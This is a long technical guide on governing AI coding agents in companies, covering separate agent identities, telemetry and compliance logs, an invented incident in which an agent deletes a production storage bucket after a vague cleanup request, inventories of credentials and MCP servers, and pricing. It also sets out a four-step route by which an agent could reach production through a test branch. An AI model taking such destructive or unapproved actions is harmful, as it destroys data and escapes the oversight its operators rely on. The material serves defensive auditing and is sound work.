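An agent can act under a person's identity or its own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used security guidance, argues in *Back to the Future* that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. If an agent uses a developer's account, the company cannot reliably tell from its records which of them took an action. A separate identity avoids this problem and lets the company cut off the agent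 without locking out the developer.

The reasons for letting an agent use a person's identity are mostly practical. NIST accepts that local agents with a user's credentials are convenient, that many developers prefer to work locally, and that such set-ups will persist. The company also has no extra accounts to review and retire. When a developer watches a five-minute session from start to finish, a log that names the developer is nearly accurate.

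A separate identity can make attribution worse if many people share it. The Claude Tag identity shows that an agent acted but not who asked. A shared identity may also collect permissions over time, as each team requests the ones its tasks need. Delegation avoids this by giving the agent its own identifier, recording the person it acts for, and limiting it to part of that person's access. NIST points to existing standards that support this approach, including OAuth 2.0, which gives a program limited access to an account without the password, and SPIFFE, which gives software an identity that other systems can verify.

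Companies can do part of this without new products by giving the agent its own login to important systems. In the online shop, a separate database account for the developer's agent would have recorded the deletion under the agent's name, though it would not by itself have prevented it. A sensible policy is to let agents use a person's identity for supervised work on a laptop, and to require a separate identity for unattended agents and for anything that reaches production.

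Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations surveyed could not clearly distinguish AI agent activity from human activity. Aembit, which sells access management for software and AI agents, commissioned the survey.

NIST has not yet produced a finished guide. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since released a summary of the comments, and the project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites feedback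 on a rolling basis. NIST bases its argument for separate identities on long experience with shared passwords and overly broad accounts, but gives no measurement of how much damage separate identities prevent.

### Reconciling licences, accounts and machines

Suppose a company has 400 Claude licences. Over 30 days, its telemetry shows 310 Claude accounts in use, and its endpoint software finds that a coding agent ran on 355 machines. These are counts of different things: people allowed to use Claude, accounts that used it, and machines that ran a coding agent. Subtracting one from another would therefore probably give the wrong number of idle licences (90) and of machines with an unregistered agent (45).

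To match the records, the security team starts with the endpoint software, which gives the machine and its local user. The company directory turns the user into an email address, and the team looks for that address in the telemetry. The result might look like this (the breakdown is invented, and assumes that each account belongs to a different person):

| What the match shows | Machines |
|---|---|
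| Main machine of someone whose account appears in telemetry | 285 |
| Second machine of one of those people | 20 |
| Claude Code running on an old API key | 22 |
| Claude Code sending no telemetry | 11 |
| Build machine with no person signed in | 8 |
| A different coding agent | 9 |
| Total | 355 |

So 50 machines have no matching account, rather than 45. The subtraction gave a lower number because 25 of the 310 accounts belong to people who used only cloud sessions and have no machine in the count, while 20 people have two machines.

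Those 50 machines need different responses. The 22 developers with old API keys should remove them, and the company can enforce this with the sign-in restriction. The company should also check the telemetry settings and collector connection on the 11 machines that aren't reporting. The build machines need a named owner from the team that runs them. Only the nine machines with a different agent clearly involve unsanctioned software, and the company has to decide whether to approve it.

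The licence count also changes. Suppose 12 of the 310 accounts carry another organisation's identifier and turn out to be personal. That leaves 298 company accounts in use and 102 licences with no recorded activity. But those 102 include the licences of the 12 people with personal accounts and the 33 developers on the API-key and silent machines, who all use Claude Code in ways that aren't recorded against their licences.

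This leaves 57 licences with no known use. The company should ask their holders before cancelling any of them, because some may use only Claude's chat features, and others may run the agent inside WSL 2, where it could be missing from both the telemetry and the endpoint records.

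## Recording what an agent did in a session

Once the security team knows who runs an agent, it can investigate what the agent did. The evidence is usually spread over several records, and some of these include the useful details only if someone turned on detailed logging before the incident.

### The kinds of record

| Record | Location | Contents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry events | The company's collector or SIEM | A separate entry for each prompt, model request, permission decision and tool result | Little content under the default settings |
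| Local transcript | The developer's disk | The conversation, with commands and their output | The developer or the agent may be able to change it |
| Vendor's compliance records | The vendor's servers | Administrative events and, for some sessions, the conversation | No conversation for many kinds of session |
| Gateway log | The company's gateway | Each request to the model, with the user's company identity | No direct view of the developer's machine |
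| Logs of the affected system | The cloud provider, database or code host | The changes themselves | A credential, but not the request behind the change |

Anthropic offers two main kinds of compliance record, the Activity Feed and session transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the Activity Feed lists events such as logins, file uploads and administrative changes, without the text of prompts or replies. Session transcripts include prompts, replies, tool calls and results. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the company builds them on its own servers from the requests that reach the model, so nobody can alter them by editing files on the laptop. For the same reason, they show what the model asked for and what Claude Code reported back, which may differ from what happened on the machine. Owners can also download an audit log as a spreadsheet file, but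 Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes it as much narrower, with no conversation content.

For Claude Code, the session transcripts cover only work on a user's own machine under a Claude Enterprise account. They leave out Claude Code's cloud sessions and any session that uses an API key or runs through Bedrock or its Google and Microsoft equivalents. A company that relies on Bedrock therefore has to get its record from telemetry, local transcripts and a gateway. Recording starts only when the company turns on the Compliance API, and Anthropic cannot add earlier sessions afterward. Anthropic advises administrators to turn it on before anyone gets access.

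Local transcripts are often the fullest record of a session. Anthropic says that anything passing through a tool is saved in them as plain text, including file contents and command output. Willison (2025), a software developer, had accumulated 379 MB of transcripts on one machine. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default.

### Reconstructing a deletion

In an invented case, a storage bucket (a container for files at a cloud provider) disappears from a company's Amazon account on 3 November 2026. Amazon's log shows that someone deleted it at 14:06 using developer Ana Ruiz's credential. The security team searches its SIEM for Claude Code events from her account in the preceding minutes and finds the deletion command.

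Each event includes a `session.id`, which identifies the session, and a `prompt.id`, which ties together everything the agent did between one message from Ruiz and the next. The team filters on the prompt's identifier and sorts by time:

| Time | Event | Main values |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | `user_prompt` | "Our storage bill is too high. Clear out the old exports." |
| 14:02:15 | `api_request` | $0.06 |
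| 14:02:15 | `tool_decision` | `aws s3 ls`; accept; source "config" |
| 14:02:17 | `tool_result` | Success after 1.4 seconds |
| 14:02:24 | `api_request` | $0.07 |
| 14:02:24 | `tool_decision` | `aws s3 rb s3://shop-exports --force`; accept; source "config"; mode "auto"; no classifier verdict |
| 14:06:35 | `tool_result` | Success after 251 seconds |
| 14:06:41 | `api_request` | $0.08 |

The agent listed the company's buckets, deleted one of them, and finished. The three model requests cost 21 cents by Claude Code's estimate. Another identifier, `tool_use_id`, links each result to its decision, which matters when an agent runs several commands at once.

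Claude Code allowed the deletion without asking Ruiz. The source "config" covers almost every kind of automatic decision. The call may have matched a rule in her personal settings, the project's settings or the company's managed settings. The permission mode, the auto mode classifier or an approval she had given earlier for the rest of the session may instead have allowed it. Anthropic states that the value doesn't indicate which applied.

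This deletion has no recorded classifier verdict. Recent versions of Claude Code record one whenever the classifier decides a call, so either a permission rule allowed the deletion or Claude Code approved it without consulting the classifier. Ruiz may have saved such a rule herself. When a developer in a terminal session answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code logs that choice once as `user_permanent` and logs later calls that match the saved rule as `config`. The team searches her older events and finds that she gave this answer for `aws s3 ls` in October. It must then check her settings file to see whether the saved rule also covers deletion.

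Claude Code logs a `tool_result` only after a tool has run, so it would not have logged one if it had refused the command. A search limited to results would therefore miss every blocked deletion.

Each event has a sequence number, but the count starts again whenever Claude Code restarts, so a resumed session can contain the same number twice. Anthropic recommends sorting events by timestamp and using the sequence number only to break ties. If Ruiz had cleared the conversation shortly before her request, Claude Code would have assigned a new `session.id`, and the team would have to look for the earlier discussion under the old one.

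### What the events leave out

The events don't show which files were in the bucket, so a reviewer can't tell from them whether those files were the "old exports" Ruiz had in mind. The `--force` option empties a bucket before deleting it, so a single tool call may have deleted tens of thousands of files, but the result event records only the size of the command's output.

The session transcript might contain part of the list, because this command prints a line for each file it deletes. Anthropic's interface cuts each tool result to 10,000 bytes by default, which is enough for roughly 200 files at about 50 bytes a line. An investigator can request up to about 1 MiB, enough for roughly 20,000 files, if Claude Code sent the model that much output.

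The events would show less if the agent had written the deletion into a script called `cleanup.py` and then run it. The event for running the script would show the complete command, `python cleanup.py`, with no mention of storage. The event for writing it would include the script's text, but Claude Code cuts any value in that field after 512 characters and limits the whole field to about 4,000. The session transcript can hold a longer script. If `cleanup.py` had already been in the repository and the agent had run it without reading it, no record of the session would contain its text, and the team would have to find the version the agent ran.

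Logs from the affected system can show deletions missing from the session record. Amazon's audit service, CloudTrail, records the deletion of a storage bucket by default, but it records deletions of individual files only if the company has already turned on more detailed logging, which is priced separately. Many databases also do not log individual statements until an administrator turns that on. A company should check these settings first on the systems whose loss would do the most harm.

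Cloud and database logs don't include Claude Code's session or prompt identifiers, so the team has to match their entries to the session by credential and by the interval between the decision and the result, here 14:02:24 to 14:06:35. If Ruiz had been deleting files by hand with the same credential then, the team might not be able to tell her deletions from the agent's in the log. This is another reason to give the agent its own credential.

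Claude Code also has a tracing feature, still in beta. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes each shell command an identifier for the tool call that started it. A company could have its own deployment scripts log that identifier, so that an investigator could trace a change directly to the tool call that caused it.

### Settings to choose before an incident

The team could read Ruiz's prompt and the agent's commands only because the company had turned on both kinds of logging. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the settings that control this, and the current documentation gives the same defaults:

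| Content | Default | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Length only | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` |
| Model's replies | Length only | `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` |
| Commands, file paths and MCP server names | Mostly absent | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` |
| Command output and file contents | Absent | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT`, with tracing on |
| Full requests to the model and its responses | Absent | `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` |
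| Local transcripts | Deletion after 30 days | `cleanupPeriodDays` |

`OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` is the most important setting for recording destructive actions. Without it, the table for Ruiz's session would show that the agent had run two shell commands, but not which ones. Claude Code does not shorten commands, but it cuts off replies, tool output and full requests at 60 KB per value, a limit that a company can change.

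By default, the setting for replies follows the setting for prompts, so a company that turns on prompt text also starts collecting the model's replies unless it sets replies separately.

A company should deliver all of these through managed settings. Once managed settings fix the collector's address, Claude Code removes any other address a developer has set. But the developer can still turn off event export unless managed settings fix that option too.

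The 30-day limit on local transcripts is short for an investigation, since a company may not notice a missing archive for months. But a longer limit leaves more plain-text copies of sensitive material on laptops, so companies with another source of transcripts may prefer to keep the 30-day limit. Claude Code can report each clean-up of old transcripts as a `retention_sweep` event, which shows the machine's retention period and whether the clean-up ran.

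Claude Code sends raw events, and Anthropic leaves detection, alerts and comparison across sessions to the company's SIEM. Someone therefore has to write a rule that flags bucket deletions and maintain it as the events change. For a few versions in 2026, Claude Code sent a `safety_event` that could identify which settings source a rule came from. Version 2.1.312 and later no longer send it, so a detection rule built on that event will match nothing and raise no error.

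A rise in blocked calls is also ambiguous, because it can come from more dangerous commands or from a partial outage of the classifier. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can record a call as blocked when its classifier check fails partway through.

### Judging whether a record is good enough

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless its records show what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. The paper also proves a simple result that is useful when choosing what to log. If a policy depends on a field that the record lacks, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied, however many events it contains.

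Suppose company policy requires a person to approve each bucket deletion when it happens. The record of Ruiz's session shows whether this policy was followed, because "config" means that nobody answered a prompt for this call. If the policy instead allows only the security team to write rules permitting such deletions, the event isn't enough to check compliance, because it doesn't identify the rule or its author.

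On the fifth question, Nian and colleagues use a four-step scale for how well a record resists tampering:

- no protection;
- append-only storage, where nobody can delete or reorder entries;
- entries linked by cryptographic fingerprints, so that changing one breaks the chain;
- digitally signed entries, which an outsider can verify.

A plain-text transcript on the developer's laptop has no protection against tampering. Events in the SIEM are safer because the developer normally can't edit them, although they still come from software on the developer's machine. The vendor's transcripts and the cloud provider's log don't depend on the laptop in this way, so they are better evidence if someone disputes what happened.

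Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies. The first, an automated scan of the code of six open-source agent projects, found 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the problems, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. These are security weaknesses rather than missing records, so they are only indirect evidence about logging. The six projects include OpenHands but none of the commercial products that most companies use.

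The second study, which is more encouraging, placed a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint inspected each call, then allowed it, blocked it or passed it to a person, and wrote a signed record of the decision. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attacks came from a curated set, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones. The checkpoint added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond. This suggests that speed is not a good reason to do without tamper-evident records.

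In the third study, researchers tested what an investigator can recover when the logs are gone. They had several agents write a text together and hid a statistical signal in each agent's words. With the agents' names removed, they could still attribute 21.5% to 24.5% of the material to the right agent, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. This method is little help in investigating a deleted bucket, because it identifies which agent wrote a passage, not which commands ran, and it works only if the signal was there from the start.

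In all three studies, the researchers acknowledge that they built the tools themselves. None of the studies follows one real system from an incident to a verdict. The five questions are the most useful part for a company, which can apply them to its own records without those tools.

### How other products compare

OpenAI's reason for agent-specific logs, which Ruiz's case also illustrates, is that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and defenders have to work out why. Codex can export events for prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers, and network connections that its proxy allowed or refused. The network events are an advantage over current versions of Claude Code, whose count of refused connections disappeared along with `safety_event`.

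Codex also uses different identifiers from Claude Code. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a `conversation.id` for the session and an OpenAI account identifier on every event. A company that uses both products has to map these to Claude Code's fields before it can search both products' records together. Like Claude Code, Codex leaves out prompt text unless someone turns it on, and administrators can enforce that setting centrally.

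The vendors differ most in how long they keep their own records. OpenAI retains compliance logs for 30 days, while Anthropic keeps captured Claude Code transcripts for six years by default. A company that uses Codex therefore has to download its logs continuously, or it may have no vendor record of a deletion it discovers more than 30 days later. The contents of the records are similar. OpenAI's export includes prompts and responses, and Elastic, whose software collects these logs, also lists tool calls, plugins and access tokens. OpenAI describes the log files as immutable and available within minutes.

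| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Session identifier in telemetry | `session.id` | `conversation.id` |
| Prompt text in telemetry | Off by default | Off by default |
| Allowed and refused network connections | No current event | Yes |
| Conversation in the vendor's record | Yes, with the gaps described above | Yes |
| Vendor's default retention | 6 years | 30 days |

For GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a company can check the same points with a trial. A developer asks the agent to delete a worthless test bucket, once from a laptop and once from the vendor's cloud if the product can run there. Someone who didn't watch then tries to find the request, the exact command, the approval and the developer's name using only the company's records. The cloud run is particularly important for Copilot's cloud agent, which leaves nothing on the laptop to inspect. The trial takes an afternoon and is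 worth repeating after major updates, as the disappearance of `safety_event` shows. It is also a good way to test a Claude Code or Codex set-up that appears complete.

### Secrets and surveillance

More detailed logs are also riskier to keep. Developers paste passwords into prompts, agents put them into commands, and the model reads configuration files that contain them. For this reason, *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026) advises leaving prompt logging off unless the security team has approved it. Anthropic warns that its session transcripts don't mask credentials or personal data.

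A SIEM that receives all this becomes a searchable store of the company's passwords that many people may have access to. An agent with access to the logs could find a credential there, as the PocketOS agent did in an unrelated file.

The best place to remove secrets is the collector, before events reach the SIEM. A company can configure it to mask anything that looks like a key or to delete whole fields. Recent versions of Claude Code send the prompt text twice, as `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so a filter that covers only `prompt` will miss the copy in `prompt_text`. Pattern matching will also miss some secrets, such as a password that looks like an ordinary word. When the team finds a working credential in the logs, it should delete the entry and replace the credential.

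The logs also show when a developer was active, how often they asked for help and, if prompt logging is on, exactly what they asked. A manager could use this to rank staff, which has nothing to do with preventing deletions. Developers who expect this may move to personal accounts, and the company would then have no record of their sessions.

The law limits such monitoring in many places. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for collecting personal data and bars a company from collecting more than its purpose needs. In Germany, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data minimisation but do not work out how to reconcile the two. A company should settle the purpose, access rules and retention period with its lawyers and staff representatives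 before it turns on prompt logging.

Anthropic normally keeps business customers' data for 30 days, but once the Compliance API is capturing sessions, it keeps session transcripts for six years unless the customer has set its own period. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* adds that shortening the period takes effect at once, and that lengthening it later does not bring back expired transcripts.

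Investigators rarely need everyone's prompts. Anthropic's example SIEM configuration, which turns on command details and leaves prompts off, is a sensible default. It gives the team the commands, decisions and results for every session. When something goes wrong, an investigator can retrieve the relevant transcript, ideally after a second person has approved the request. Anthropic logs each use of the Compliance API, so the company can also check who has been reading transcripts.

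This arrangement depends on having a transcript to retrieve. For sessions run through Bedrock or with an API key, the only copy may be the short-lived one on the developer's laptop, so a company has a stronger case for collecting those prompts in a separate store that only a few investigators can open.

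## Listing the systems an agent can reach

The record of Ana Ruiz's session shows which storage bucket her agent deleted, but not what else it could have deleted. To find out, the security team has to list the agent's effective reach, preferably before an incident. In May, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and five partner agencies issued guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* describes the guidance's core instruction as knowing exactly what an agent can reach before giving it access, and revisiting that inventory as the agent's access changes.

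The team can build the inventory in three layers:

1. The connections that someone has set up for the agent, such as MCP servers.
2. The access the agent inherits from the machine it runs on, such as saved logins and keys in files.
3. What each credential permits in the system that accepts it.

The first layer is the easiest to collect, but a team that stopped there would miss most of what Ruiz's agent could do.

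### Connections set up for the agent

By default, Claude Code users can connect any MCP server. Anthropic reviews servers before listing them in its directory but doesn't audit their security.

Claude Code keeps MCP settings in two main places. A `.mcp.json` file in a code repository lists the servers a team shares, and `~/.claude.json` in the developer's home folder lists private ones. The security team can collect the first from the code host and the second through its device management system. Both files can contain credentials, so the collection script should strip them before it copies anything.

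The team needs both files because a private entry can replace a shared one. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), when several places define the same server, Claude Code uses the developer's private entry for that project instead of the one in the repository. A reviewer who reads only the repository might approve a server called `orders` that Ruiz's agent never uses, because her own file lists a different address under that name.

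Build pipelines need a separate check. In an interactive session, the developer has to approve a server listed in `.mcp.json` before the agent can connect to it. In a pipeline, the agent connects to every server listed in its branch's copy of the file, except those the company has excluded, so an edit on one branch can add a connection that nobody approved.

Telemetry shows which connections Claude Code actually loads. It also covers plugins, which are packages that can add MCP servers, hooks and other extensions. The setting that adds commands to the record, `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`, also controls most of the names here:

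| Event | When Claude Code sends it | Default content | Added by the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mcp_server_connection` | A server connects, disconnects or fails to connect | Type of connection, where the configuration is, whether a plugin provides the server | Server name |
| `plugin_installed` | A plugin finishes installing | Whether it came from an official Anthropic marketplace | Names and versions of third-party plugins |
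| `plugin_loaded` | A session starts (one event per enabled plugin) | Whether the plugin adds hooks or MCP servers, with "third-party" in place of most outside names | Third-party names |
| `hook_registered` | A session starts (one event per hook) | When the hook runs and which settings define it | The pattern that selects the hook's targets |

With the setting off, a company can still count third-party plugins, because Anthropic includes a stable code for each one, calculated from its name and marketplace. A code that appears on only one of 400 laptops may be worth checking before one that appears on all of them.

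Even with the setting on, the events leave out details that the team has to look up in the configuration files. A server's name is whatever label the developer chose, the connection event has no field for the server's address, and the hook event doesn't include the script that the hook runs. Claude Code sends `plugin_loaded` and `hook_registered` only when a session starts, so if a plugin stops appearing in these events, the developer may have removed it or may not have started a session recently.

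Lists of remote servers go out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched the internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third search, 193 were missing from the fourth, three days later. Many public servers are probably experiments, so a company's own servers should last longer.

Configuration files can go stale because people rarely edit them. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories and found that 58% had only one commit, or saved version. The median file was four months old, so many may not have needed an edit yet.

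Linked GitHub accounts also belong on the list. Once someone links an account to the company's Claude organisation, features such as automatic code review can act on that account's repositories. An Owner can restrict linking to approved accounts, but this restriction is off by default, and existing links keep working until someone removes them.

The restriction also doesn't limit cloud sessions that employees start themselves, because those use each employee's own GitHub access. If Ruiz can write to 60 repositories, so can her cloud sessions, even if the company has approved only one account with five repositories. The inventory therefore has to include each developer's GitHub repository permissions as well as the list of linked accounts. On Enterprise plans, the Compliance API records each time an account is linked or unlinked, which helps the team keep that list current.

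### Access inherited from the machine

An agent with a shell can reach a cloud account without an MCP server. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), Codex and Claude Code investigated live cloud infrastructure using read-only credentials and the cloud provider's command-line program. Many developers' laptops already have such a program and a saved login that may allow far more than read access.

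To list this access, the security team can run a script under the developer's own account, since the agent normally runs under that account too. The script should look for:

- saved logins for cloud providers and code hosts;
- keys and passwords in environment variables and in project files such as `.env`;
- database addresses in configuration files, especially production ones;
- internal networks that the laptop can reach, including through the company's VPN.

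It should report where each credential is and which service it belongs to, but not its value.

A search for text that looks like a key will miss some credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studies skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It notes that existing detectors don't cover credentials written into a skill's plain-language instructions, printed as program output or passed through environment variables. So the team should also ask developers which systems they log in to.

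Many of the keys the script finds will no longer work. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. The team can test each key with a harmless request, such as asking the service which account the key belongs to, and deal first with the keys that still work.

Network access also needs testing because the agent's settings can be misleading. Anthropic warns that even if a company blocks Claude Code's web-fetching tool, an agent with a shell can still reach any web address through `curl` or `wget`, two common download programs, unless a separate network restriction stops it. The team can try to connect to each production database from the laptop, once with the VPN on and once with it off, and record which connections succeed.

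For sessions in Anthropic's cloud, the team should check the cloud environment's variables and network access level instead of searching a laptop. Anthropic warns that anyone who uses an environment can read its variables, so they can also read any key stored there.

This layer changes fastest. A developer who logs in to production at night to fix an outage adds an entry in seconds and may forget it for months. Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* (2026) presents a draft standard, written with two other vendors, that calls for an accurate record of each agent's owner, components and effective access. Docker says the record should rest on current evidence from the running agent rather than the configuration approved six months ago. All three companies have products to sell, but an automatic weekly scan would serve much of the same purpose.

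### What each credential permits

A credential may allow more than its purpose suggests, as the PocketOS credential did, so the team should get its permissions from the system that accepts it. A database can list an account's rights on each table, a cloud provider can show the policies attached to a role, and GitHub shows a person's rights on each repository.

Many MCP servers use a second credential for the service behind them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 servers that use OAuth and found that 81 connected to another service using access the user had delegated. For such a server, the inventory should include what the second credential permits, since that determines what the agent can change.

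The team should also record the worst thing the agent could do in each system. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. The term covers a deletion that the developer allowed in advance, but not one that needs a second person's approval.

Read-only access can also cause lasting damage. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person has to approve each reply, the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route.

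An agent's permissions can change even when nothing on the laptop does. When an administrator adds a right to a role that 50 people share, every agent using that role gains it at once. The team should recheck permissions whenever a role changes. Salomon and colleagues include the date of last verification in their minimum record of an exposure. That date is worth adding to every entry so that reviewers can spot old ones.

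### One developer's laptop

After the bucket deletion, the security team makes an inventory for the agent on Ruiz's laptop. The result is invented but typical of the problems above:

| System | Credential | Read or write | Production or test | Worst single action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon storage | Access key in `~/.aws/credentials` | Both | Production | Delete the bucket of customer invoices | Platform team |
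| Orders database | Password in `~/.claude.json`, for an MCP server | Both | Production | Delete every order | Data team |
| Test database | Password in the project's `.env` file | Both | Test | Delete all test data | Ruiz's team |
| Code repository | Saved GitHub login | Both, except on the main branch | Test | Delete a colleague's branch | Web team |
| Build pipeline | Same GitHub login | Can start test jobs | Test | Fill the queue and delay other people's tests | Release team |
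| Issue tracker | OAuth login, through an MCP server | Both | Production | Delete a project's issues | Support team |
| Files on the laptop | Ruiz's own account | Both | Neither | Delete work that she hasn't uploaded | Ruiz |

The MCP configuration revealed only two of these systems, the orders database and the issue tracker. The script found the others.

Checking permissions in the orders database itself showed that the account can delete rows, which changed its entry. Ruiz had described the database as read-only because the MCP server offers only queries, but that limit is in the server's code. If the agent took the password from the configuration file and connected with an ordinary database program, the limit wouldn't apply.

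The owner is whoever can change the permission. Ruiz can remove the password from her laptop, but only the data team can make the account read-only, which would fix the problem for everyone who uses the account.

### How two harmless entries lead to production

If the company restricted the storage key and the database account so that neither could delete production data, the agent could still damage the live shop by combining the code repository with the build pipeline. The table would not show this risk, because it lists the repository and the pipeline as test systems.

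The company has stored the key it uses for releases where any job in the repository can use it, including jobs on test branches. Ruiz asks the agent to fix a test that fails because a database column is missing. The agent could then reach production in four steps:

1. It finds the command that adds columns in the release instructions and copies it into the test job's file, along with the reference to the release key.
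2. It pushes the change to a new branch, which Ruiz's login allows.
3. The push starts the test job, which runs the copied command with the release key.
4. The command changes the structure of the production database.

The agent never sees the release key, and a search of the laptop wouldn't find it. If the copied command also deleted an old column, the shop would lose the data in it.

Automatic tools are not yet good at finding such paths. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental check for a related combination, in which one part of an agent's set-up reads a credential and another sends data over the network. The check flagged six public repositories, but none contained the suspected leak. Five were flagged for ordinary use of a key with the service that had issued it.

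A person can find many of these paths by checking, for each row, whether the agent can read a credential there that works somewhere else, and whether it can change anything there that another system will run with that system's own credentials. In Ruiz's case, the second check reveals the path from the repository to the release key. The team should add the combined path to the table as a separate row, with an owner, and treat it as an open vulnerability until someone closes the path.

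### Approved lists of MCP servers

After finding a production password in an MCP configuration, the company may want to control which servers developers can connect. Claude Code offers two main ways to do this. The company can put a file called `managed-mcp.json` on each machine, which makes Claude Code load only the servers in that file, with a few exceptions such as connectors that the desktop app supplies. Or the company can let developers keep adding servers themselves, but only ones that match an approved list.

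An approved list is easy to get wrong. Claude Code merges the company's list with the developer's own unless the company turns on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, so developers can otherwise approve more servers themselves. Anthropic warns that a server's name is "not a security control", since a developer can call any server `github`. The list should instead match the server's web address or the exact command that starts it. The approved list doesn't apply to built-in servers, such as the one that controls the Chrome browser, but a company can block them with a separate list of forbidden servers.

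An approved list only filters the servers that people add. It doesn't help developers find approved ones, and Claude Code has no built-in catalogue, or registry, for that, so some companies use a separate product. JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* describes a setup in which an administrator approves servers in JFrog's registry and then copies the settings that the registry generates for Claude Code. After each change in the registry, someone should check that the copied settings still match it.

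GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes a similar list for Copilot. A server must pass every layer of policy, and Copilot blocks any server whose configuration it cannot verify. When GitHub announced the feature in August, it applied only in the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line program and the VS Code editor. A company whose developers use Copilot elsewhere would need to check whether the list works there.

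None of these lists limits what an agent can reach through a shell. If the company blocked the MCP server for the orders database, the password would still be in Ruiz's configuration file, and the agent could use it with a database program. The lists are still useful because they reduce the amount of unreviewed code on developers' machines and the number of outside services that receive company data. But the orders database should stay in the inventory until someone changes the password or narrows the account's permissions.

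### What researchers have found in public set-ups

Kapner and colleagues at Red Hat and Ben-Gurion University looked for risky settings in 3,171 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 2,660 combined several kinds of agent configuration, and the rest were collections of skills. A scanner checked the files and a second program repeated the checks. A model then judged the disputed cases, and one of the researchers reviewed the findings by hand.

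Among the 1,063 set-ups with MCP configuration, 24.5% named at least one package without specifying an exact version. If the package's maker, or someone who has taken over the maker's account, publishes an update, the same configuration can run different code. Checking the start command against an approved list doesn't prevent this if the command leaves out the version.

Only 2.5% of all set-ups gave the agent broad permission to run commands without asking, for instance by allowing any Python program. Among the 533 set-ups with hooks or settings files, the share was 12.6%. These figures are weak evidence of how many agents have broad access in practice, because Kapner and colleagues measured only the permissions declared in the repositories, and developers normally store their personal settings and credentials elsewhere. The sample also over-represents people who publish their set-ups, and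 company repositories may differ.

The study also shows how easily a scanner can misread a permission. Both programs treated a broad permission for `find`, a file-search command, as dangerous because `find` can delete files and run other programs. But according to Claude Code's documentation, such a permission doesn't cover those uses, so the researchers had to remove 62 findings.

Zhou and colleagues examined running servers instead of configuration files. They used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 candidates, then sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection. That left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one false positive.

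Of the live servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29% relied on a fixed key, which works for anyone who copies it, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected seemed to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the 40.55% overstates how many put real data at risk. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

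Neither study covers servers inside company networks, which public search engines cannot find. But a company can run the same checks itself. It can scan its own repositories with the scanner that Kapner and colleagues published, and it can try connecting without a credential to each internal MCP server in its inventory. If a server lists its tools, every agent on that network can probably use them.

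## Measuring and limiting what agents cost

An agent's cost depends mostly on how much text the model processes, rather than on the access that determines how much damage it can do. Companies have to watch this cost because heavy use of agents has exhausted annual budgets in months. An unexpected rise in spending can also be an early sign that an agent is running unsupervised.

### How billing by token works

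Vendors charge for model use by the token, which is about four characters of English text. Anthropic explains that Claude Code sends the full conversation with every request, so a file the agent opened at the start of a session is part of every later request.

Prompt caching keeps this affordable. The provider stores text it has already processed, usually for a few minutes, and charges much less when the next request reuses it. Storing the text is a cache write, and reusing it is a cache read. The cost of a request is then:

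> cost = (new input × input price) + (cache writes × write price) + (cache reads × read price) + (output × output price)

New input here means text that the provider processes without storing. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists these rates for Claude Opus 5.5, a model intended for long coding tasks:

| Kind of token | Price per million |
|---|---|
| New input | $4.00 |
| Cache write, stored for five minutes | $5.00 |
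| Cache read | $0.20 |
| Output, including the model's reasoning | $20.00 |

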